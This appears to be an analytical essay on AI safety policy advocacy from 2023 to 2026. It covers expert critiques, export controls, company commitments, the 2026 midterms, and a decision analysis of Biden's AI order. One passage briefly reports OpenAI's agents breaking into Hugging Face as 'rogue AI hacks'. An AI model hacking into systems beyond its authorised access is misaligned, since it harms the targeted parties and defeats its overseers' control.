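These scores are rough judgments. The export controls get "partly" twice, for example, because the government published the rules but much of the advice behind them was private. The table also can't prove that the four properties cause scrutiny, because it compares four famous efforts with five choices chosen because they were less discussed.

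### What 17 experts called mistakes

In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether their field had made any big mistakes. Their answers fell into several themes, and each expert could raise more than one.

| Criticism | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
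| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 |

The themes did not include alliance with one party. Ben Cottier came closest to raising the subject when he warned that nothing gets done once an issue is polarized, but he was complaining about the quality of debate on sites such as Twitter.

The theme's absence is weak evidence that the experts saw no problem. The sample was small and informal, and the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. One expert supported a pause, but the other 13 who didn't criticise it may not have discussed it. Many of the 17 were technical researchers, who may have known little about what advocates were doing in Washington.

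The experts also disagreed about what the mistakes were. Four thought some advocates sounded too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought advocates were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. One reader of the results suspected that the list came from two camps complaining about each other, one that wanted the field to be less theoretical and less extreme, and another that wanted it to be more independent of the companies and more active in policy.

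The doubts about the three leading companies concern choices made years before the four policy efforts. Worries about AI safety played some part in founding all three. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might still have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT widely had made policymakers pay attention. The founders were well known, but there was no date on which anyone could say their plan had failed.

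### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Members of both parties supported limits on China's access to chips. Trump later rescinded a separate January 2025 Biden rule that controlled chip exports to much of the world.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy listed the controls among the most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, on these and other policies. In *Heramb Podar's quick takes*, Podar also called the controls a step in the right direction and came away more hopeful about governing AI through computing power. Another critic, reviewing much the same policies as Muehlhauser, thought the controls were now helping to drive an arms race between the United States and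 China.

To decide between them, a reviewer would have to estimate how far Chinese companies would have got with unrestricted access to chips, and whether the two governments would have raced anyway. The advocates' share of responsibility for the export controls is just as uncertain, because officials also wanted to slow China's military and might have imposed the controls without any advice from people worried about AI catastrophes.

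Politicians gave voters little reason to think about these choices. Jordan Schneider recalled in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that export controls came up only once when Trump debated Biden in 2024. Both parties supported the controls, so neither could gain much by investigating them.

Support from both parties did not protect advocates from being seen as partisan either. Leicht observed in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that they had added hawkish export controls to their platform without losing the political liabilities they already had.

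### Company commitments

Leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models, then made more commitments at international summits at Bletchley Park in Britain that November and in Seoul in May 2024. Some companies also wrote responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. Advocates who relied on these promises got them quickly and without a vote, but governments had little power to enforce them.

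Leicht counts the summit commitments among the field's early successes, and Muehlhauser includes the companies' own policies on his list of progress. The critic who blamed export controls for an arms race thought the company policies were largely ineffective and had delayed regulation that doesn't depend on companies supervising themselves. In the 2024 interviews, Evan Hubinger defended the policies as sensible and criticised Conjecture, an AI startup, for attacking them as too weak.

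The charge that companies' voluntary promises delayed legislation needs evidence, such as a legislator who held back a bill because of them. California's experience suggests the opposite. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish safety protocols, and several already did so voluntarily, so the promises may have made the law easier to write and harder for companies to oppose.

Voluntary arrangements have also survived a change of president. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes Trump's June 2026 order as the first federal review framework for frontier models. The order still lets companies decline to take part.

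### Fellowships and other unseen work

The Horizon fellowships drew more outside scrutiny than the other choices in this section, but most of it concerned who paid the fellows. Neither Politico's reporters nor the watchdog group that objected to the arrangement measured whether the fellows improved a bill or changed a senator's mind. Muehlhauser mentions only that Horizon fellows regularly work with Republicans.

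The effects of placing AI fellows in Senate offices are hard to measure because senators take public responsibility for their staff's work. A reviewer could compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. That would be fairer than comparing host offices with the rest of Congress, since an office that asks for an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI.

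In November 2023 a commenter who worked at OpenAI argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that others undervalue the work of Washington insiders and the compromises it requires. People outside Washington find it hard to see how insiders contribute to big wins such as executive orders, the commenter wrote, and the insiders can't talk about it. The same commenter also thought insiders had been too slow to speak openly about the danger after ChatGPT came out.

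Secrecy can also hide failures. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the dialogue with OliviaJ under which the comment appeared, habryka said he had heard of people in Washington who recruited fellow effective altruists into important policy jobs and asked them to keep quiet about their connections. He worried that this secrecy would conceal any trouble it caused, since the people involved would have reasons to cover it up and accusing them would be risky. If something did go wrong, he expected it to happen suddenly and the field to lose public trust that it could hardly win back.

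OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, was more sympathetic. One congressional office had reportedly taken someone less seriously after that person mentioned extinction. Journalists also tended to mention links to effective altruism only as a warning. But OliviaJ disliked people playing down their fears or connections, and thought they should answer honestly if asked.

Both arguments apply to the commenter's own example. Trump revoked Biden's order 14 months after it was signed. Outsiders who can't tell how much credit insiders deserve for the order also can't tell how much blame the insiders deserve for the party fight over it.

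### The shortage of Republican sponsors

The order's reporting duty had no public Republican endorsements, and nobody announced a decision to go without them. An author from the Center for AI Policy has criticised their absence most directly.

Ball, who later worked in Trump's White House, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe fit better on the political right than on the left. He said that progressive critics of AI hate technology too much to believe that large companies are about to build something important. If he is right, advocates overlooked natural allies. But even if their ideas were compatible, it doesn't follow that any particular Republican would have sponsored a bill in 2023.

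Some people in the field think funding held back right-of-centre work on AI policy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has funded most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he thought the work was held back by a shortage of good proposals rather than money. He said his team had searched for promising right-of-centre projects for years and recommended them to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions.

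A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups, and that its staff didn't meet most of the people who could do the work. If so, the shortage of proposals is partly a result of the donor's preferences and doesn't show that those preferences were harmless. It would help to see the right-of-centre proposals that funders turned down before 2024, but funders rarely publish their rejections.

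### Waiting before speaking publicly

According to habryka, AI policy specialists spent about five years urging others to say less about extinction in public and to stay away from journalists. They feared the field would look ridiculous and politicians would refuse to listen. After FTX collapsed in late 2022, people began ignoring this advice. The pause letter and the extinction-risk statement followed, and habryka thinks these public warnings are what moved policy.

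He thought advocates could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were already interested. But he offered this as only one possible account, since politicians might have laughed at such warnings before ChatGPT. OliviaJ also doubted that advocates could have spoken loudly before then without the backlash they feared.

The OpenAI employee on LessWrong agreed that the wave of interest in regulation probably couldn't have come before ChatGPT, and criticised insiders only for their caution afterwards. The distinction is useful because insiders had little evidence in 2021 that officials would listen, but by the spring of 2023 they could see officials asking questions. Another commenter doubted that brave public statements deserved much credit, because ChatGPT had let people see for themselves what AI could do.

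There is also a case for continued caution. *tlevin's shortform* argued that radical proposals can make a whole group look unreasonable, while small successes are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for next time, though tlevin knew of little systematic evidence on either side. Biden's order fits this argument poorly, because it was a modest success that proved easy to reverse. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* challenges the similar idea that advocates should settle for small steps because a pause is politically impossible, using the example of SB 1047, which failed even though its demands were fairly modest.

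Advocates were cautious about their choice of subject as well as their timing. Transformer reported that the field had long avoided everyday concerns such as lost jobs, for fear that these would push extinction risk out of legislation. Its writer thought those concerns might instead get politicians to consider extinction risk.

### What broader retrospectives mention

The next table covers five retrospectives from 2024 or later: the 17 interviews, two essays by Leicht, Muehlhauser's posts, and the reply by the critic of export controls. They are a convenience sample from a web search for discussions of the field's mistakes. Each considers several choices. The table leaves out articles about a single effort, because they would only add a point for their own subject.

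Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) was the earliest broad verdict by a policy analyst in this group. He argued that advocates had pushed for binding rules too soon, when the dangers were still hypothetical and the costs were immediate, and had provoked an organised opposition. He thought they should have concentrated on building institutions such as the AI safety institutes.

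| Choice | 17 interviews | Leicht, 2024 | Leicht, 2025 | Muehlhauser | Critic's reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the Biden administration | – | Mixed | Mixed | Credited | Faulted | 4 |
| Company commitments | Mentioned | – | Credited | Credited | Faulted | 4 |
| Chip export controls | – | – | Mentioned | Credited | Faulted | 3 |
| Keeping away from the public | Faulted | – | Mentioned | – | Faulted | 3 |
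| SB 1047 campaign | – | Faulted | Mentioned | – | – | 2 |
| Pause letter, or calls for a pause | Faulted | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Fellowships | – | – | – | Mentioned | – | 1 |
| Shortage of Republican allies | – | – | – | Discussed | – | 1 |
| Extinction-risk statement | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Muehlhauser appears in the first row because it includes the AI Safety Institute as well as the order. He credited the network of institutes but left out the order, and the critic pointed out the omission. The critic thought the order had done a lot of good but had made AI risk partisan by mixing extinction with short-term issues.

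The retrospectives do mention some of the less scrutinized choices. Company commitments appear in as many of them as the work with Biden does, and export controls appear in more than SB 1047 does. But most of these mentions are only a sentence or two, whereas whole articles have been written about SB 1047, including Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*. Few retrospectives mention the fellowships or the shortage of Republican allies, and little has been written about either at length.

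The table's totals are fragile because they reflect about three independent views. Leicht wrote two of the five retrospectives, and the critic was responding to a list much like Muehlhauser's.

### Why reviewers passed over these choices

Partisanship doesn't explain the overall pattern of scrutiny, though it may explain some of the attention to Biden's order. The pause letter had no party label, yet it drew criticism immediately. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) cites five critical responses and describes a growing conflict between those worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its future dangers. The shortage of Republican sponsors is the choice most directly about party, but four of the five retrospectives leave it out.

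Secrecy explains the lack of scrutiny better for the fellowships than for export controls. Critics of the fellowships had something to examine once Politico published the names of host offices in October 2023, even though the offices belonged to both parties. Anyone could read the export control rules, so secrecy can't be the main reason reviews of them were thin.

The controls may have drawn little scrutiny because they worked, since a review limited to failures would leave them out. But policies that succeed are sometimes reviewed too. Leicht analysed the AI safety institutes because he thought they had gone well, noting that they had built up expertise and met much less resistance than binding rules.

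Low stakes could plausibly explain the lack of scrutiny only for the fellowships, which began with a small budget and staff. Chip controls affect relations between the world's two largest economies, and company commitments cover the most capable models.

Only one explanation for the lack of scrutiny fits all five choices, which is that none had a result that could be dated. Advocates who waited too long, or who never called a Republican senator, did not fail on any particular day. But five choices are too few to confirm this explanation, and they were picked because they had drawn little scrutiny. A better test would start with a funder's complete list of AI policy grants from 2023. One person would score each project on the four properties, and another, who hadn't seen the scores, would count each project's reviews.

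## The same choices judged before and after two elections

The pause letter, the extinction-risk statement and the SB 1047 campaign were over by the time Trump won in November 2024, and the work with Biden's administration ended two months later. Someone who judges these efforts differently after an election may have new information, or may be reacting only to the result, which would be outcome bias.

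Before the 2024 election, reviewers mostly discussed one effort at a time. Axios judged in September 2023 that the pause letter's organisers had failed to get a moratorium but might still slow AI down. A year later, Dean Ball thought Wiener had put too much into SB 1047, while Transformer blamed the bill's defeat on a dishonest opposition campaign.

### Verdicts after Trump's victory

In early 2025 the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor rejected the whole strategy in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argued that people who feared AI had already made a disastrous mistake by persuading software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, which inspired them to found OpenAI and its rivals. He said they were now telling governments the same thing. He expected the US government, once convinced, to develop AI for the military instead of regulating it to a halt, because he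 thought it had developed every powerful new technology of the past hundred years for military use. He also complained that advocates could not explain why slower development would be more careful.

Landau-Taylor wrote after Trump's victory, but he expected the same from any American government. Trump's June 2026 order slightly supports Landau-Taylor's prediction because it lets the National Security Agency choose which models qualify for review, though a voluntary review is very different from a military programme to build AI.

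Readers on LessWrong responded to his point about slowing down. One wrote that most people who want more time want it for technical research on controlling AI, and that this research accumulates even if institutions never improve. Another doubted that even a century of research would be enough.

In April 2026, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies asked on the same site whether the field had lost for good. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes the plan as of mid-2024. Advocates would buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop if their models became dangerous. Researchers would then use AI to help with safety research and turn the results into technical and policy solutions.

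The author's answer was no, but the second part of the series gives five reasons for pessimism:

- Companies seemed unlikely to keep their promises, and even Anthropic had made its policy much less strict.
- AI was advancing quickly.
- The most ambitious technical research had mostly not paid off.
- The field had put most of its talent into Anthropic.
- Trump's administration opposed AI safety, had revoked earlier policies and had antagonised allies whose cooperation the field needed.

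On politics, the author blamed the administration much more than the advocates, calling it "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic", but admitted that the failure of many policy plans showed the author's own naivety in 2024. Only the fifth reason depends on who won the election. The author also remembered thinking on election night that AI governance was now in "hard mode". That memory may be accurate, but the author recorded both it and the description of the 2024 plan 17 months later.

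One reader objected that the plan had belonged to a single group within the field. Another thought that insulting the administration was a political mistake, because nobody can solve a national problem while half the voters feel hated. This reader suggested that Anthropic could have won trust on the right by publicly tackling evidence of racial bias in AI models. A third replied that the author hadn't insulted voters. The second reader's complaint resembles Richard Ngo's charge that people in AI policy had sided with the Democrats.

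*Have we already lost?* listed the public's support for SB 1047 and the survival of government testing institutes among its reasons for hope. Some readers were less hopeful. One feared that the parties would divide over AI as the 2028 primaries approached, and that popular anger about AI would produce policies that did nothing to prevent extinction or even made it more likely.

In November 2025, voters had not yet divided by party over AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described worries about AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party". But he noted that Democrats had just won state and local elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI.

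### The midterm results

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November 2026, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Pelosi, who had opposed his bill, endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Chan is also a Democrat, so the party would have kept the seat either way.

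Alex Bores, who had introduced New York's RAISE Act, had already lost his Democratic primary in June. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, the funding network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million for him. The industry had beaten the candidate it feared most, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On primary night, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

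NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 10 of the 17 candidates for Congress whom Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future had the better record because it chose many safe seats. The table omits those seats and shows the main races that Gage discusses.

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
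|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stricter rules | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost, and Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, for lighter rules | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |

A candidate's party predicts the result much better than the candidate's backers do. In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary, beat Republican Scott Singer, whom Public First had supported.

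Estimates of the two sides' spending differ because they cover different things.

| Estimate | For stricter rules | For lighter rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | At least $54 million | Public First (its own figure) and Leading the Future |
| Gage | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | Spending that all AI-focused funds had reported to federal election officials by 6 November |

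The lower figures probably leave out spending on state races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. Anthropic was the biggest known donor on the side of stricter rules. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported in September that the company had raised its gift to Public First Action to $40 million. By either estimate, the supporters of stricter rules spent more. But Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, much of it on Republicans who lost.

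Voters' views on AI are harder to judge. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and about two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But an October New York Times/Siena poll found that less than 1% considered AI and data centres the most important issue, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11. These figures are compatible because a voter can call many issues major but choose only one as the most important.

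The clearest votes about AI were on data centres. Communities voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The Cato Institute pointed out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The results strongly suggest that people in those places wanted more say over new data centres, but they are weak evidence of what Americans think about the risk of extinction from AI.

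### How reviewers explained the results

Politico Magazine published the best-known account of how the "doomers" won. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on that account, the turning point came in May 2025, when the industry used its influence in Trump's administration to seek the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban failed, and the attempt united consumer campaigners, competition groups, technology policy veterans and engineers who had grown rich from AI but feared it. They succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and, above all, data centres. In the 2026 campaign, 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024.

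On this account, the winning coalition formed after the four policy efforts, in response to the industry. Its message was very different from the 2023 statement, which fits the experiments in which arguments about extinction moved people less than arguments about jobs or children. But candidates may have run the advertisements because data centres were already unpopular, so the number of advertisements doesn't measure how many votes they won.

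*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quoted people who thought AI had hurt Republicans. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes agreed that her party's message on AI had put voters off. She said the promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, was more cautious in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP*. He said the Iran war and its effects at home had been among voters' main concerns, though the party's ties to technology companies had not helped.

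Some supporters of AI regulation were cautious too. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer had written the week before the vote that this was not "the AI election", and he repeated it the day after. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction-risk statement, called the results a success for supporters of regulation. But its newsletter *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also said that AI's effect on the races for Congress was unclear, since more voters named corruption, the cost of living and other issues as factors than AI.

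Conservative writers disagreed. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) put petrol prices, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and weariness with Trump ahead of AI, but suggested that local anger about data centres might have changed who turned out to vote. In one part of Texas, the writer had seen more yard signs against data centres than for candidates. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) denied that Democrats had won by running against technology. It cited Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat and the founder of a technology industry group, who observed that the party's candidates for governor did better if they didn't support bans on data centres. But those candidates ran in different states, so the comparison can't show that supporting a ban lost anyone votes. Democrats who supported some form of moratorium won in Ohio, Georgia, Wisconsin, Maine and Michigan.

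The Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem* blamed Amodei for the public's distrust. Its pro-AI writer argued that people were rejecting executives rather than AI itself, because those executives warned of disaster while racing to sell the product. If so, the distrust helped the case for regulation, whatever Amodei intended.

In September a Townhall columnist who considered the fear of AI a moral panic warned that data centres could cost the Republican Jon Husted his Senate seat in Ohio. The forecast is useful because the columnist made it before the vote and did not want it to come true. Husted lost, but so did other Republicans in places where data centres were not a major issue. Two political scientists in The New Republic's *Transcript* attributed the results mainly to a national wave against an unpopular president. One of them, Jake Grumbach, said that parties now "rise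 and fall together" in such elections.

### Who changed their minds, and when

The table compares what the same people and outlets said or did in three periods. It also includes Landau-Taylor, whose essay falls in only one period.

| Who | Before November 2024 | November 2024 to October 2026 | After the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 | Signed the narrower SB 53, then ordered new safety rules | – |
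| Amodei | Did not sign the pause letter | Called for a slowdown but thought a pause in 2023 had made little sense | Proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself |
| Hawley | Proposed licences for advanced AI | Proposed government evaluation of advanced models | Backed a national halt to new data centres |
| Transformer | Blamed SB 1047's defeat on dishonest opponents | Said this was not "the AI election" | Thought strong AI laws much likelier |
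| Politico | Reported on a donor-backed network of AI advisers in Washington | – | Explained how the "doomers" won |
| Center for AI Safety | Its sister group called the SB 1047 veto disappointing | – | Welcomed the results but found AI's effect unclear |
| Sacks | – | Accused AI companies of seeking rules to suit themselves | Still worried about it |
| Author of *Have we already lost?* | Relied on company promises, as recalled in 2026 | Expected the promises to fail and blamed the administration | – |
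| Landau-Taylor | – | Thought the strategy could not work | – |

Nobody in the table judged the same effort in all three periods. The verdicts after the midterms mostly concern campaign money, data centres and future laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, and Cato's analyst discussed the election without returning to the pause letter, the statement or Biden's order.

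Newsom and Amodei moved towards stronger rules in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face but before anyone knew who would win the midterms. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered the hack, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Nine days later Newsom told state agencies to develop safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The hack was new information about the danger, and it would have been just as informative if Republicans had gone on to win. But Newsom could also read the polls, so he may have been responding to the election result he expected.

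Hawley's timing looks more political. He backed a national moratorium on data centres the day after his party's defeat, and The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) suggested that other Republicans might be rethinking their positions. But Hawley had wanted strict rules for AI since 2023, so the election may have affected when he spoke more than what he believed. Sacks kept his view after his side lost, but that doesn't show whether his view was right.

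An election can also be a good reason to change a forecast. After the results, Hashim expected a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass early in 2027. He reasoned that Democrats had more seats, Republicans would be readier to defy Trump, and fewer members of Congress would be afraid of industry money. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Congress has changed, but not for judging whether Wiener drafted SB 1047 well or whether the pause letter's organisers chose the right demand.

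A reader can test a changed verdict by asking whether the reason for it would still hold if the other party had won. Landau-Taylor's argument about military research would still hold, as would the first four reasons in *Have we already lost?*. The test rules out blaming the work with Biden simply because Trump won, or praising it because Democrats won two years later.

### Whether the midterms vindicate the earlier efforts

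Defenders of the earlier efforts can point to Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, made his AI record central to his campaign, and won a swing district. He is a better example than Wiener, who won in a safely Democratic city. But Democrats without such a record also won swing districts, and Colorado's original law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risks.

Many objections to data centres were about electricity bills, noise and secret deals, which also had little to do with the four efforts. The organisers of the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement did not campaign about power bills, and SB 1047 would have regulated models rather than where data centres are built. Voters may have learned from those efforts that AI could be dangerous and then opposed a nearby data centre for that reason. To show this, a researcher would need to find people who had heard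 the warnings first and opposed data centres because of them.

The industry's reaction is a more plausible link. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act gave companies reasons to organise, and Leading the Future then made Bores its first target. NDTV Profit reported that his defeat mobilised AI safety advocates. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047 and was Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. The earlier campaigns may therefore have helped by provoking opponents into a damaging mistake, but that would have been luck and would not show that the campaigners had planned well.

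The results also left supporters of stricter rules with more allies among Democrats than among Republicans. Public First had deliberately backed candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The Atlantic's Rogé Karma, whom Hot Air quoted, wrote that Trump had given Democrats "exclusive political use of the AI backlash". If Democrats keep using that backlash against Republicans, AI regulation could become more partisan than it was under Biden.

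Democrats will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman told NDTV Profit that anyone serious about passing regulation should therefore build a broad coalition. His group gains if nothing passes, but he was right that a bill would need votes from both parties. Democrats may not stay united either. One party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) that "there is no plan", and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* they expected the party to split into several camps, some wanting to halt data centres and others to start with routine disclosure rules.

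The defeat could narrow the gap between the parties if some Republicans decide that their alliance with technology companies lost them votes. Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, came out in favour of state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Republicans who had ignored public concern and sided with "Big Tech". The first Senate votes on frontier AI in 2027 will be better evidence than such comments, because Republicans who support a bill will have to defend it to their voters.

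## Judging the efforts by what was known at the time

Anyone who knows that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI will struggle to judge fairly whether advocates were right to help write it. A reviewer can do better by first assessing the choice as it looked in October 2023, and only then considering the revocation.

Successes should also be judged by what was known at the time. Amstat News (2026), a statisticians' magazine, calls a bad decision that turns out well "dumb luck", which is dangerous because people repeat the decision.

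### The procedure

1. Fix the date of the choice, and set aside everything people learned after it.
2. List the alternatives that the people choosing could really have taken.
3. Recover the odds from polls, forecasts and statements of the time.
4. Estimate how good or bad each possible result would be, and weight it by its chance of happening.
5. Look at what happened, and decide how much it should change the answer.

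Anyone judging a decision should list the alternatives before considering the result. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result makes people notice options the decision-maker never considered, even though the decision-maker would have overlooked the same options had the result been good. If advocates should have looked harder for Republican allies in 2023, that is true regardless of who won the 2024 election.

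Old forecasts can also mislead. In January 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether anyone would revoke or materially amend Biden's order before November 2028. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) shows a forecast of 89%, but that is the last forecast before the question closed on 20 January 2025, more than two months after Trump won. It doesn't show that everybody expected the revocation before the election.

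### What people could know in October 2023

In early October 2023, about four weeks before Biden signed the order, traders on the betting market PredictIt gave Trump about a 73% chance of winning the Republican nomination and Biden about a 69% chance of winning the Democratic one (Ballotpedia, 2023). On Smarkets, another betting market, Biden seems to have lost the lead around the time of the signing. MNI's *Biden Leads Trump On Betting Markets Following Arizona Decision On Abortion* (2024) reported in April that he was the favourite there for the first time since October.

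A New York Times/Siena poll was worse for Biden, who trailed Trump in five of six battleground states that he had won in 2020, according to Siena College Research Institute's *Among registered voters, Trump tops Biden in Nevada by 11 points* (2023). But the interviews ran from 22 October to 3 November, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and the results came out on 5 November, after the signing. Even in January 2024, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) found the markets divided, with two at 50-50, a third favouring Biden and a fourth favouring Trump. A fair estimate for October 2023 is about even odds of a Republican president.

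A Republican president would not necessarily have revoked the order. Biden had kept Trump's earlier orders on AI (Route Fifty, *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order*, 2025), and Trump did not promise to cancel Biden's until a rally that December (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). On another Metaculus question, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, forecasters at one point put the chance that the reporting requirements would still be in place at the end of 2025 if he won at 29%.

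That forecast came after the order, so it is only a rough guide. If it was about right, and a Democrat would certainly have kept the order, the order had about a 65% chance of surviving. If every Republican would have revoked it, the chance was 50%.

The prospects for a law looked much worse, though not hopeless. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop of about 20 forecasters and experts, which Will Aldred of Metaculus wrote up. Participants saw little chance of US policy that would meaningfully reduce extinction risk before 2027, and put the chance of compulsory reporting on large training runs by 2026 at 15%. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

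News from Congress supported the same conclusion. In July, Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) expected no comprehensive AI law to advance before 2024. KUNC's *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* (2023) reported in September that Kevin McCarthy, then the House speaker, opposed a new AI agency, and that the House was facing a government shutdown and opening an impeachment inquiry against Biden. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic leader of the Senate's AI caucus, was more hopeful and thought a package might pass the following year, according to The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely*.

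Four days before the signing, Chuck Schumer said that the parties were not yet fighting over AI and that proposals were months away. He had spoken to the new House speaker, Mike Johnson, but did not know Johnson's views on AI legislation. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Schumer's "top, quick priority" was protecting elections. Even a successful AI bill might therefore have left out reports on frontier models.

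### The order against waiting for a law

The values in this calculation are invented. Suppose the order has a 50% chance of surviving and is worth 10 points if it does. If a new president revokes it and Republicans turn against AI safety, the result is worth minus 4. Waiting for a law that both parties support has a 10% chance of success. Such a law would be worth 15 points because it would last longer and could require more than the order. If no law passes, waiting is worth nothing.

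- Order: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −4) = 3
- Waiting: (0.1 × 15) + (0.9 × 0) = 1.5

On these figures, both options score 1.5 if a backlash subtracts 7 points, and the order is better if the backlash subtracts less. A critic who accepts the odds but rejects the order must therefore believe that the harm from a backlash would be more than 70% as large as the good from a surviving order.

Other assumptions can reverse the answer.

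| Chance the order survives | Cost of backlash | Chance of a law | Score for the order | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 10% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 4 | 10% | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 10% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 25% | 3 | 3.75 |

If everything else stays the same, waiting is the better choice once the order's chance of survival falls below about 39% or the chance of a law rises above 20%. The election odds make an estimate below 39% for the order's survival hard to defend for October 2023. Someone who trusted Heinrich's optimism could have defended a 25% chance of some AI law, but a law on frontier models was less likely.

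The calculation disadvantages the order by assuming that signing it eliminates any chance of a law. If a 5% chance of the same law remained, the order would gain up to 0.75 points.

It also treats the order as the advocates' decision, when it was Biden's. They could choose only whether to help with the safety provisions. Without their help, he would probably still have signed an order with the passages on equity and disinformation that conservatives attacked. Waiting would score minus 0.5 rather than 1.5 if the whole backlash would have come regardless, but that assumption is too generous to the advocates, because RAND's funding and its part in the drafting gave Ted Cruz material he would otherwise have lacked.

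A better alternative may have been to find Republican endorsements before helping with the order. Suppose this halved the harm from a backlash to 2 points but risked losing the reporting duty, because Biden would not wait or the Republicans would insist on voluntary reports. If the duty went through, the order would be worth 4 points instead of 3, so seeking endorsements would be the better choice as long as the risk of losing the duty was below 25%. Saying the advocates should have sought endorsements first is a stronger criticism than saying they should have waited for Congress.

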